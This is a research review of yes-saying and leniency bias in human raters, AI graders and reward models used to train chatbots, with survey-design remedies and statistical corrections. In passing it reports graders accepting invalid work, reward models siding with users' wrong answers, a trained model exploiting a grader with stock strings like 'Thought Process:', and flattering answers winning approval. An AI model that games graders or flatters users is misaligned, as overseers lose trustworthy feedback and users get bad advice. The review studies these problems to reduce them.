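Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a much more consistent lean toward acceptance when models judged other models' work, and called it "agreeableness bias". They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then asked the same models whether the feedback was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models. Most graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

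Overall accuracy hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback is right 91% of the time, while one that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time. For training, the first grader's J (the share of good work it accepts minus the share of bad work it accepts) is only 0.21.

Other automatic graders err in the opposite direction. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether AI agents had completed their tasks, and every model's programs were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. The table also includes two maths graders that Gupta and Joshi describe.

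| Grader | Correct work accepted | Wrong work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 14 models, judging feedback on programs | Over 96% | Under 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, same task | 84% | 54% |
| A language model checking maths answers | 84% | 66% |
| AceMath-7B, a reward model for maths | 61% | 98% |
| Checking programs written by 19 models | 21–70% | 79–96% |

As with human raters, the grader may have missed the mistakes, so a plainly useless answer is a better test of whether it says yes automatically. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama 3 70B accepted such answers 81% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6% of the time. In one training run with a susceptible grader, 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". These strings raised the rate of false approval above the rate for ordinary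 wrong answers, so they triggered something in the grader. A grader with a fixed habit of saying yes would have approved both equally often.

A difference between the tasks, rather than a preference for either word, could explain why the same kind of model leans towards yes in one study and no in another. A grader that reads superficially can miss faults in the feedback, and will then say yes when asked whether the feedback is valid. Superficial reading can also make a model miss a clause in a contract, so it will say no when asked whether the contract contains that kind of clause, as in some of Braun's tasks.

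If that is right, reversing the question won't fix the leniency. A grader that overlooks a mistake will say yes to "Is this valid?" and no to "Is this invalid?", approving the work both times.

### What a checklist changes

A checklist that names what a report should contain can lead a grader to answer "no" when something is missing. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), graders judged reports, some of which lacked a finding they should have included. When the graders gave only a verdict, Claude Sonnet passed all of the incomplete reports, Haiku 83% and Opus 75%. With six checks written by hand, the grader caught every flaw and still passed 96% of the correct reports.

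The yes/no format made almost no difference. The grader caught every flaw whether the six checks appeared as a yes/no list, as a paragraph, or as items to score from 1 to 5. The leniency came from the lack of a stated standard. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result for exam answers. Small models given a rubric gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, but without a rubric, scores rose and graders disagreed more.

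A bad checklist can be far too strict. When a model wrote the checks, graders passed at most 4% of the correct reports. Errors add up quickly if a report must pass every check. With twelve independent checks that each pass a correct report 80% of the time, only 7% of correct reports would pass them all.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a checklist also lets the grader ignore anything not on it. If the criteria for the café answer cover tone, rent and next steps but not the number of villagers, the flattering answer could get full marks.

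Criteria that describe faults help against automatic yeses. If a grader says yes automatically to a share s of the criteria, the expected score is:

observed score = (1 − s) × true score + s × (sum of all points)

Suppose the good features are worth 10 points in total and the faults −4. Automatic yeses then pull every score towards 6, which helps bad answers most. If the faults are worth −10 instead, automatic yeses pull scores towards zero, so a flattering answer with a positive score gains nothing from them, even if it gets more of them than a blunt answer does.

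### "Right?" and "maybe?"

A grader's prompt may also reveal which verdict somebody wants. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) measured how much such hints affect models' answers about 20 personal decisions. The study covered 45 models in its first version, in July 2026, and 106 in the October version. In one prompt, the user is choosing a name for a cat and asks, "Is Luna the better choice?" In other versions, the user writes "Luna is the better choice, right?" or "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Parikh asked about both options of each decision so that a model's own preference cancels out.

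On average, models said yes 48% of the time to the neutral question, 41% when it ended in "right?" and 68% when it ended in "maybe?" Of the 106 models, 103 said yes more often with "maybe?" than with "right?" With "maybe?", the yes rates for the two options add up to 136%, although they can't both be better. Some of this may be reasonable, since either one might be better.

The effect of "right?" depends on the neutral question it is compared with. It lowered agreement by 7 points in the comparison above, by 1 point when the prompt named both options, and by 17 points when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?" The effect also depends on the model's age. In the first comparison, "right?" raised agreement by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

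Newer models still defer to users, however. When the user said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Newer models therefore seem to resist a particular phrase more than the preference behind it. The questions were about personal choices, so the effect could be much smaller for a grader checking facts. Still, a developer who wants an independent verdict should leave the user's opinion of the answer out of the prompt.

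Parikh also tested four openly published models at successive stages of training. The choice between "right?" and "maybe?" made no clear difference before post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and earn rewards. After post-training, it made a difference of 10 to 28 points.

### Reward models that side with the user

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models can also favour agreement. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models on questions that each model could already answer correctly. They added the user's suggestion to the question and checked which answer scored highest.

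| Reward model | Prefers the user's wrong answer | Prefers the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | Over 99% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model shows the clearest bias towards agreement, since it almost always follows a right suggestion and follows a wrong one more than half the time. By contrast, the judgments of DeBERTa, an older model, seem unstable whatever the user suggests. It chose only 60% of these right answers when the user suggested them, though it had chosen all of them unaided.

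Fein and colleagues tried to remove such biases from inside the models. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged h over examples with a feature and over examples without it, and took the difference between the two averages as the feature's direction, p. After scaling p to length 1, they subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

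This reduced biases related to length and to expressions of uncertainty. It failed for agreement because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Inside these models, agreement overlaps with signals that are useful for judging answers. A reward model corrected this way might stop favouring the café owner's bad plan but might also give a lower score to an answer that rightly endorses a good one.

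### Does reversed wording work on AI graders?

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI graders to score answers on ordinary scales and then on reversed ones, where 1 meant excellent. Gemma 4 31B gave a summary the same score 98% of the time when it repeated the task, but only 81% when the scale was reversed. All seven graders showed some effect of this kind. Averaging the results from the ordinary and reversed scales helps a little.

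Averaging the two directions brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though the gains were small. For example, Gemma's rank correlation with human ratings of summaries rose from 0.394 to 0.408. Averaging any two scores can reduce random noise, but Gemma's repeated scores hardly varied, so noise reduction is unlikely to explain much of its gain. Kim and colleagues didn't test yes/no verdicts.

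Huang's results are closer to that case. Averaging the model's answers to opposite yes/no questions gave a view of each dilemma that correlated strongly with what the model wrote in its own words (median 0.87). Asking for free text may be the simpler remedy. The model writes its decision without fixed options, and another model classifies it. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the statements and never assigned opposite decisions to the same statement.

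Reversing a statement with "not" is risky with models, as it is with people. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models disagreed 80% of the time with statements such as "They should NOT rob the store", apparently because they overlooked the "not". Commercial models made this mistake much less often.

Repeating the same question doesn't show how much the answers depend on its design. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets as offensive or hateful under 12 task designs. Repeated runs of one design agreed closely, but the share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful typically varied by almost 6 percentage points between designs. It varied by about 3 points when people labelled the same tweets with different versions of a questionnaire.

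Developers can also bias a grader towards yes through the sample verdicts in its prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that were mostly "yes" raised the grader's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus, while an equal skew towards "no" had almost no effect. A developer who took the examples from users' ratings could easily create a skew towards yes, since about three quarters of the ratings in the Claude samples were thumbs-up.

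## Which ways of asking reduce the bias?

The surest way to prevent automatic yeses is to ask a question that can't be answered "yes", such as which of two opposed statements the rater agrees with or how accurate an answer is. Such questions reduced acquiescence in some surveys and made no clear difference in others. They also do little about raters who sincerely like being agreed with. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, so applying it to the design of feedback screens is extrapolation.

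### Two opposed statements

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises against asking people whether they agree with a statement, and recommends asking them to choose between two statements instead. When Pew tried both formats on one of its regular questions about values, the overall results were very different, and so was the pattern of answers among more and less educated people.

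YouGov tested three wordings of a question about British help for Ukraine in a randomised experiment. Of the people asked whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough, 22% agreed. Adding "or disagree" to the question didn't reduce agreement, which was 24%. A third group chose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", and only 17% said "too little". A drop of five to seven points is about what acquiescence would produce. But the third question also had a middle option, which could have attracted people who were only slightly dissatisfied.

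For the café answer, a developer could replace the thumbs with "This advice is sound" and "This advice has a serious flaw". A hurried rater then has nothing to say yes to, though they may pick whichever statement comes first, so the developer should randomise the order. If a share f of judgments go to the first statement regardless of content, the observed share choosing "sound" is:

P = f/2 + (1 − f)q = ½ + (1 − f)(q − ½)

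Habit now pulls every answer's approval rate towards 50% instead of 100%. This can make good and bad answers look more alike, but it can't lift an answer that most people would reject above one that most would accept. In the earlier example, a flattering answer with 50% true approval beat a correcting one with 70%, by 75% to 73%, because half of the judgments of the flattering answer were automatic yeses. If the same people had automatically picked the first statement instead of saying yes, the flattering answer would get 50% and the correcting one 68%.

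The two statements have to be fair opposites. In January 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A developer who writes "has a serious flaw that could ruin the user" would probably get more rejections too, but because the wording leads the rater.

The developer could also keep the yes/no format but ask half of the raters whether the advice is sound and the other half whether it is flawed. If a "no" to the second question counts as approval, the formula is the same, with s in place of f. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021) describe problems with mixing wordings in *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*. It is hard to write an exact opposite, because "not interesting", "uninteresting" and "boring" don't mean the same thing. Someone who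 rejects a negative statement also has to work through a double negative. Giving each rater the same wording throughout would at least avoid mistakes from switching between the two.

None of this stops a rater from choosing "sound" because the answer agrees with them. People also favoured answers that agreed with them when they compared answers instead of replying yes or no.

### "How accurate is this?"

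An item-specific question asks directly about the quality that matters and offers answers to match. Dykema and colleagues explain why this should be easier than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. Suppose a survey asks whether you agree that medical researchers work extremely hard to protect people's privacy. You first decide how hard they work, perhaps "pretty hard". Then you compare that with "extremely hard", decide whether the difference amounts to disagreement, and look for an option that fits. If the question is "How hard do they work?", you can skip the comparison and give your estimate.

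A "no" is also easier to misinterpret than a point on a scale. If a rater says no to "Is this answer about the right length?", the answer could be too long or too short.

Dykema and colleagues found 20 experiments that compared the two formats. The table shows how many studies favoured each format on four measures. Validity means that a question measures what it should, reliability means that it does so consistently, and straightlining means giving similar answers to every question in a list.

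| Measure | Item-specific better | Agree/disagree better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Reliability | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Acquiescence | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Straightlining | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Dykema and colleagues recommend item-specific questions for most purposes. The evidence somewhat supports this, but only half of the studies of acquiescence found an improvement. The agree/disagree and item-specific versions of a question usually differed in other ways too, such as the order of the options or whether there was a midpoint, so removing the word "agree" may not have caused the improvement.

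Reviewers differ on how strong this evidence is. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* reports that item-specific scales give better measurements. UWSC, the University of Wisconsin survey centre where Dykema works, calls the evidence "more mixed than one might expect".

*Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) compared agree/disagree questions with item-specific ones in two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study, using questions about whether people feel they can influence politics. The two formats were equally reliable and valid, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce, who should benefit most from item-specific questions. Either the agree/disagree format did little harm in this survey, or switching to item-specific questions didn't remove the harm.

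*Tipping scales* (Schrage, 2021) describes a mail survey with a more encouraging result. About half of the 1,002 returned questionnaires asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I consider myself a leader". The others asked how well each statement described them, from "completely" to "not at all". The second scale produced lower averages on half of the positive statements. People using it also gave more varied answers and repeated the same option less often.

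The new scale had a drawback for statements that most people rejected. It had four degrees of "yes" but only one "no", so people who disagreed strongly and people who disagreed mildly had to give the same answer. On an accuracy scale from "completely" to "not at all", merely useless advice and dangerous advice could both get the lowest rating.

A developer could ask "How accurate is this advice?" and offer five options, each labelled in words and ordered from low to high. Some of the research reviewed by Dykema and colleagues supports this design. The question directs the rater's attention to accuracy rather than charm. But a lenient rater can still call bad advice "mostly accurate" unless the options define the standard, with wording such as "contains an error that would change the decision". And if the café owner believes in her plan, she will sincerely choose "completely accurate".

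Item-specific questions may help raters who judge hundreds of answers less than they help survey respondents. People spend longer on these questions largely because the options change between questions, and eye-tracking studies show them reading those options more closely. When researchers put the questions in a grid with the same options throughout, the difference in response time disappeared. A rater who answers "How accurate is this?" three hundred times also sees the same options every time.

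### Praising the tone and rejecting the advice

Some people accept a price because they have no other way to show they support the project. *A New Psychological Approach to Dichotomous Choice CVM* (Cook, 1999) mentions a survey about preserving an Australian salt lake in which 67% of people would pay $20 and 57% would pay $100. People who vote on a price have to accept all of it or seem to oppose preserving the lake, whereas naming their own amount would let them show support by offering one dollar.

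To reduce yea-saying, Blamey, Bennett and Morrison (1999), in *Yea-Saying in Contingent Valuation Surveys*, proposed a "dissonance-minimizing" format that lets people support a project while refusing to pay for it. They compared it with a plain yes/no vote and with graded answers, and called the results encouraging.

Cook tested a similar format in a mail survey about filling in abandoned gold mines in Victoria, Australia. Half of the 2,000 questionnaires offered only yes or no as answers to a price. The other half began with a question about whether people supported the project in principle, then offered several ways to accept or refuse the price. The table shows the share who accepted in each format.

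| Project | Price (Australian dollars) | Plain yes/no | Support asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mine | $2 or $5 | 56% | 60% |
| One mine | $20 or $50 | 30% | 23% |
| 21 mines | $2 or $5 | 74% | 68% |
| 21 mines | $20 or $50 | 51% | 36% |

The new format had the largest effect on the larger project at the higher prices, where people have the most reason to support the cause but refuse to pay. The questionnaires that used it also had a higher response rate. However, Cook found no significant overall difference between the formats for either project, and each percentage comes from fewer than a hundred people. With the new format, one estimate of the average value fell from $53 to $22 for the larger project but rose from $10 to $14 for the smaller one. The format is promising, but this trial doesn't establish that it works.

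Approval labels have a similar problem when a rater notices a mistake but doesn't want to mark down a kind answer. Asking about tone and correctness separately would let the rater report that they liked the tone but the answer was wrong.

Suppose 40 of 100 raters think the café advice is sound. The other 60 see the problem with the number of villagers, but half of them press thumbs-up because the answer was encouraging. A single button shows 70% approval. If separate questions work as intended, the advice gets 40% for soundness and a separate score for tone. The developer then has to keep the two scores apart, because if training adds them together, a warm tone can again make up for bad advice.

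The order of the questions may matter. In October 2003, Pew asked Americans whether same-sex couples should be able to make legal agreements that gave them the same rights as married couples. When the question followed one about same-sex marriage, 45% were in favour, compared with 37% when it did not. People who had just opposed same-sex marriage may have been more willing to support legal agreements. Similarly, a rater who has just praised a response's tone may find it easier to reject its advice, or the good impression may carry over. A developer could test this by randomising the order.

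### Grades and "not sure"

A rater who is torn between yes and no might give a more honest answer on a scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". Ready, Whitehead and Blomquist tried such scales in two price surveys (*Contingent valuation when respondents are ambivalent*). The scales produced slightly more usable answers than plain yes/no votes, but people were ambivalent over a wide range of prices.

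Ready, Whitehead and Blomquist thought that ambivalent people cautiously lean towards no in a plain yes/no vote. Cook thought they lean towards yes, because most of them value the project a little and "no" seems to deny that. If Ready, Whitehead and Blomquist were right, offering grades wouldn't remove many false yeses, because ambivalent people would already tend to vote no.

Whitehead, Huang and colleagues (1998), in *Construct Validity of Dichotomous and Polychotomous Choice Contingent Valuation Questions*, found that yes/no and graded questions gave consistent and similarly precise estimates of willingness to pay, but people who gave graded answers were less sensitive to information. That would be a serious drawback for AI feedback, because a rater who learns that the village has only 400 people ought to change the grade.

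Developers can train on grades without converting them back to yes or no. The penalty L that Meta used also works when the label ℓ is a fraction, and it is then smallest when the prediction p equals the average grade. Suppose "definitely yes" counts as 1 and "probably yes" as 0.75. If people who approve automatically choose "probably yes", the inflation falls from s(1 − q) to s(0.75 − q), where q is now the average grade from everyone else. With s = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the inflation is 13 points if they choose "probably yes" and still 18 if they choose "definitely yes".

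Adding a "not sure" button for raters who can't judge an answer may not reduce the bias. In price surveys, Carson and colleagues found that a "would not vote" option left the results unchanged. The button could even increase the effect of wording among those who still answer. Suppose 20 of 100 raters say yes automatically, and half of the other 80 press "not sure". If the developer discards the unsure raters, 20 of the remaining 60 say yes automatically, so s rises from 0.2 to 0.33. The gap between the original and reversed wording then grows from 20 points to 33.

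A one-sided question can also draw in people who would otherwise stay undecided. In another experiment, YouGov asked some people a neutral question, whether the United Kingdom should withdraw from the European Convention on Human Rights or stay in it. 48% chose to stay, 20% chose to withdraw, and 32% took neither side. Others read that the UK should remain "so that everyone can enjoy strict legal protection" of their rights, and 61% agreed, 21% disagreed, and 18% took neither side. The 13-point rise in support for staying almost matches the 14-point fall in undecided people. Some of them may have found the argument persuasive, so the rise can't be attributed to acquiescence alone.

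According to Dykema and colleagues, people use the middle of an agree/disagree scale to say that they have no opinion, don't know or have mixed feelings. A feedback screen should therefore offer "partly right" and "can't judge" as separate options. Counting "can't judge" as half an approval would reward answers for being hard to check.

### Certainty, warnings and consequences

A second question can expose a hasty yes. Cook cites a price survey in which 22% of people accepted a price but then named a lower amount when asked for the most they would pay. Only 2.4% rejected the price and then named a higher amount.

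Economists more often ask how sure people are and count the unsure yeses as noes. Champ and colleagues did this in a 1997 study that compared promised donations with real ones. When they counted only yeses from people who were completely certain, the promises came close to the real donations. Other studies might need a different cut-off.

On a feedback screen, the same rule could easily correct too much. Suppose s = 0.2 and q = 0.5, so 100 raters give 20 automatic yeses and 40 considered ones. If raters are certain of three quarters of the considered yeses but only a quarter of the automatic ones, 35 yeses remain. Six in seven of these are considered, up from two in three, but the approval rate falls to 35%, below the true 50%.

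Recoding could also favor flattering answers, since someone like the café owner may be completely certain that her plan will work. Suppose 60% of raters approve a careful correction and half of those are certain, while 55% approve a confident, flattering answer and four fifths of those are certain. If only certain approvals count, the correction has 30% approval and the flattering answer has 44%.

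Warning people about a bias before they answer can reduce it. Cummings and Taylor (1999) told some people that respondents often vote yes more readily when they don't have to pay, and asked them to vote as if the payment were real. Their votes then resembled those of people who did have to pay. Developers could similarly use a feedback screen to warn raters that people often approve of answers that agree with them, and ask raters to look for a mistake before deciding.

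Haghani and colleagues reviewed 56 articles on ways to reduce hypothetical bias, including warnings, solemn oaths, reminders about budgets, extra time to think and certainty scales. They concluded that these methods work overall, with some variation, and recommended that researchers routinely use at least one. Their conclusion summarises what each study reported and isn't a pooled estimate of the effect's size.

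This evidence has two limits when applied to approval labels. The review covered only experiments in which people choose between options, so the methods can't have worked by reducing automatic yeses. Some studies also had no real payments for comparison and checked only whether the method changed hypothetical answers, so a warning that made people understate what they would pay could still look like a success. A warning on a feedback screen might likewise make raters reject good answers along with bad ones, so the developer should test it on answers of known quality.

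Another approach from the price surveys is to persuade people that their answers may affect a real decision. The equivalent for raters is to tell them that a model will learn from their labels. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite research showing that this changes people's labels, but that some people override their own judgment to teach the AI a norm they want it to follow. Sophie's trainers did something similar when they rewarded the baking tray to give her a hint. Bonuses for accuracy also made little difference to raters or survey respondents.

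### Equal effort for yes and no

Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that raters may approve an answer just to avoid the form that follows a rejection. The simplest remedy is to require the same work after either verdict, or none. A company could also collect the verdicts for a whole batch before asking for reasons, so that raters don't learn which button saves time.

Extra work after a thumbs-down, such as filling in a form, can raise approval in two ways even if people have no habit of saying yes. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of an answer and 40 don't. If they are paid raters who can't skip the answer, and a quarter of the 40 press thumbs-up to avoid the form, approval rises to 70%. If they are users, and a quarter of the 40 close the form without finishing, those ratings are lost and approval is 60 out of 90, or 67%.

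If developers ask everyone for a reason, fewer people will give feedback, and those who do may have stronger feelings. A list of ready-made reasons also influences the answers. After the 2008 US election, 58% of voters chose the economy as the issue that mattered most when Pew offered it as an option, compared with 35% who named it unprompted. A developer who lists "too negative" but not "factually wrong" would misjudge why people reject answers.

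### From the labelling screen to the trained model

Changes to a labelling screen can affect a model trained on the labels. In an early experiment, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023) asked 917 people to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts and collected three labels per tweet for each layout.

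| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick whatever applies | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

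People applied both labels least often when everything was on one screen. As in Pew's comparison of tick lists with yes/no questions, either skimming or yes-saying could explain the difference. Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

They then trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout. At detecting offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (which weights the two classes equally) of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. It came last even when tested on labels from its own layout. Its predictions also differed most from those of the other models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its agreement with each of the others was 0.68 to 0.75, while their agreement with one another was 0.86 to 0.90.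 For hate speech, the differences followed no such pattern.

The experiment shows that the layout affects a trained model, but not which layout is best, because nobody knows the correct label for each tweet. The models also only classified tweets. A chatbot trained on approval can change its answers to get more approval, so a biased layout might have a larger effect on it.

When people labelled all their tweets for one category and then all of them again for the other, they applied each label less often if it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second batch. If fatigue also explains the lower rates, it made these raters more lenient towards the tweets, which goes against the idea that tired people say yes.

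Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether developers can change how people judge by rewording the question alone. People compared pairs of short clips from a game in which a vehicle collects coins and drives to a goal. One clip might earn more points while the other showed better decisions, and the researchers tried to get people to judge by one of these two standards. Changing the question had a significant effect in some settings but not others. Training people to apply a standard worked better, but when they had to apply it to a new game, training on one of the standards had no effect, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Better instructions may therefore work best when the task is short and familiar.

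Ordinary users, who rate fewer than one answer in a hundred, won't fill in a long form. A developer could keep the simple thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for them and put more careful questions to paid raters and a small random sample of users. The table compares the remedies, none of which reliably stops people from liking answers that agree with them. Having someone else judge the answer may reduce this tendency more than any change of wording.

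| Remedy | Evidence | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed statements in random order | Agreement 5 to 7 points lower in one experiment, which also added a middle option | Yes-saying |
| Positive wording for half of raters, negative for the rest | Balances automatic yeses in theory, but people misread negations | Yes-saying |
| "How accurate is this?" | Less acquiescence in 4 of 8 studies, but no gain in validity in a US election survey | Yes-saying, and leniency if the options define a standard |
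| Separate questions on tone and content | Fewer yeses at high prices, but no significant overall difference | Leniency towards a pleasant answer, and liking agreement only if the rater sees the mistake |
| Graded answers | About the same results as yes/no | None clearly |
| "Not sure" | No effect in one price survey, and can raise s among those who still answer | None of the three, but reduces guessing |
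| Counting unsure yeses as noes | Brought promised donations close to real ones in one study | Yes-saying, if automatic yeses are less certain |
| Warning about over-agreeing | Often reduces hypothetical bias, but untested for approval labels | Possibly leniency and liking agreement |
| Telling raters that a model will learn from their labels | Changes labels, but not always towards honest opinions | Unclear |
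| Equal effort for yes and no | People reject less when rejecting takes more work | Yes-saying to save effort |

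## Can the bias be measured and removed afterwards?

Developers can estimate how many yeses were automatic and correct for them, but only if they asked the question in both positive and negative forms when they collected the labels. Approval that comes from low standards or liking agreement is harder to remove, because the developer has to know which answers deserved approval. A blunt correction can teach a model to disagree with users who are right.

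### Solving for the automatic yes

Suppose a developer randomly asks half of the raters "Is this good?" and the other half "Is this bad?" Under the formula P = s + (1 − s)q, the shares who say yes are:

P_good = s + (1 − s)q

P_bad = s + (1 − s)(1 − q)

Adding them cancels q and leaves 1 + s. For the café answer, 76% and 44% add up to 1.20, so s is 0.2. Everyone who says no answered on content, so we can calculate q from the noes. 56% say no to "Is this bad?" and 24% say no to "Is this good?", so q is 56/(56 + 24), or 0.7.

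The same calculation reverses the ranking in the earlier example where a flattering answer beat a correcting one.

| Answer | Yes to "Is this good?" | Yes to "Is this bad?" | Sum | s | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | 73% | 37% | 1.10 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Flattering | 75% | 75% | 1.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The developer has to estimate s separately for each type of answer, because correcting both of these answers with their average s of 0.3 would leave the flattering one ahead, 64% to 61%.

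To use the correction in training, the developer could train one reward model on each wording and combine their predictions. The log-odds of q are:

r = ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln((1 − P_bad) / (1 − P_good))

The correcting answer gets a reward of 0.85 and the flattering one gets 0. In the earlier training example with β = 10, flattery would then fall from 20% to below 0.1% instead of rising to 41%.

Measuring the bias takes a lot of ratings. With 100 raters per wording, an estimate of s = 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.13. Reducing the margin to 0.02 takes about 4,100 raters per wording, so developers would have to pool ratings across many similar answers.

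The result depends less on the theory of acquiescence. In the shift model, a tendency to agree is added to the rater's opinion, so the log-odds of q are half the difference between the log-odds of P_good and P_bad. This gives 68% for the correcting answer and 50% for the flattering one, almost the same as before.

The two questions have to be real opposites. Otherwise, someone who finds an answer mediocre may say no to both, which offsets automatic yeses when the two yes rates are added. If the share of people who say yes automatically, s, is 0.2 and a fifth of the people who answer on content say no to both, the sum is only 1.04, and s appears to be 0.04. Fewer answers would fall between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" than between "good" and "bad".

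*Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) recommends a related check for AI models that label text. The developer asks the model for a paper's main type, then asks what is not the paper's main focus, and looks for contradictions between the answers. This can expose incoherent labels, but it can't estimate s, which requires yes/no questions with exactly opposite meanings.

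### Sincere approval of a bad answer

Now suppose nobody says yes automatically, but 90% of raters call the flattering café answer good because it is kind or because they share the owner's hopes. The same people say it isn't bad, so only 10% say yes to the reversed question. The two yes shares add up to 1, which gives s = 0 and q = 0.9. The estimate of s is correct, but the correction leaves the bad advice with 90% approval.

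Leniency and overlooked mistakes have the same effect, so a sum close to 1 tells the developer to look for causes other than acquiescence.

Removing automatic yeses could even help a flattering answer. Suppose a technical correction is hard to check and has s = 0.3 and q = 0.5, while the flattering answer has s = 0 and q = 0.6. The correction leads 65% to 60% in the raw data but trails 50% to 60% after the adjustment.

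### Ability and standards

Raters who approve bad answers may not notice the faults, or they may notice them and approve anyway. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It assumes that each answer makes some impression of quality on the rater, who approves if the impression is above a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, measures how different good and bad answers look to the rater. The criterion, c, measures where the rater sets the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models' decisions about when to act, gives the formulas:

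d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

For approval labels, H is the share of good answers that the rater approves, and F is the share of bad answers that the rater approves. To measure H and F, the developer needs a set of answers whose quality is already known. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. A negative c means that the rater approves readily.

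| Rater | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Neutral | 74% | 26% | 1.3 | 0 |
| Neutral, but poor at spotting faults | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neutral, with s = 0.2 | 79% | 41% | 1.0 | −0.3 |

The lenient rater can tell good answers from bad ones as well as the neutral rater can, so the developer could keep both raters and adjust for the difference in standards. The last row shows a weakness of this method, which is that automatic yeses make the neutral rater look more lenient and less able, although the rater's standard and ability haven't changed. Reversing the question would reveal the error, because the same rater would then look too strict, while a truly lenient rater would still look lenient.

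A stricter standard for accepting values would explain why the AI sceptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected more of both the right and the wrong ones. They may have been more accurate partly because most of the values were wrong, which favoured strict raters.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection to study how five AI graders accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations. Half of the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, such as a budget limit, and the evidence of the mistake was always visible. Some recommendations also came with a written account of the checks the recommending model had supposedly made.

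A detailed account made some graders stricter rather than more trusting. As a group, the graders caught over 99% of the mistakes with or without the account. But the share of correct recommendations that the most affected grader rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the account became more detailed. The effect was concentrated in three openly available models, while two Claude models barely changed. A correction for a grader's standards may therefore stop working when the developer changes what the grader sees.

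### Strict and lenient raters

Examiners who mark essays also differ in strictness. A common remedy is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each answer and the severity of each rater together. For a yes/no label, its simplest form is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − ρ

Here θ is the quality of the answer and ρ is the severity of the rater. An answer with θ = 0.5 gets approval 82% of the time from a rater with ρ = −1, but only 38% of the time from a rater with ρ = 1. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a fuller version separately to human and AI raters. That version adds terms for what the rater is judging, such as accuracy or style, and for each step on a scale with more than two options.

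*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied such a model to ratings that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models and people. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models, but after the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Unusually severe raters had scored one of these two models.

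Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present this as a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately for each source because they couldn't estimate one for all the sources together, so the adjusted scores may not be fully comparable across sources. The new ranking shows that rater severity can matter, but it doesn't establish which summaries were best.

The method also needs several raters to judge the same answers, or chains of shared answers that link the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer. Ordinary thumbs-up data doesn't have this overlap. If a user approves everything, she may be lenient or may have received good answers. Raising her ρ and the θ of all her answers by the same amount would fit the data equally well.

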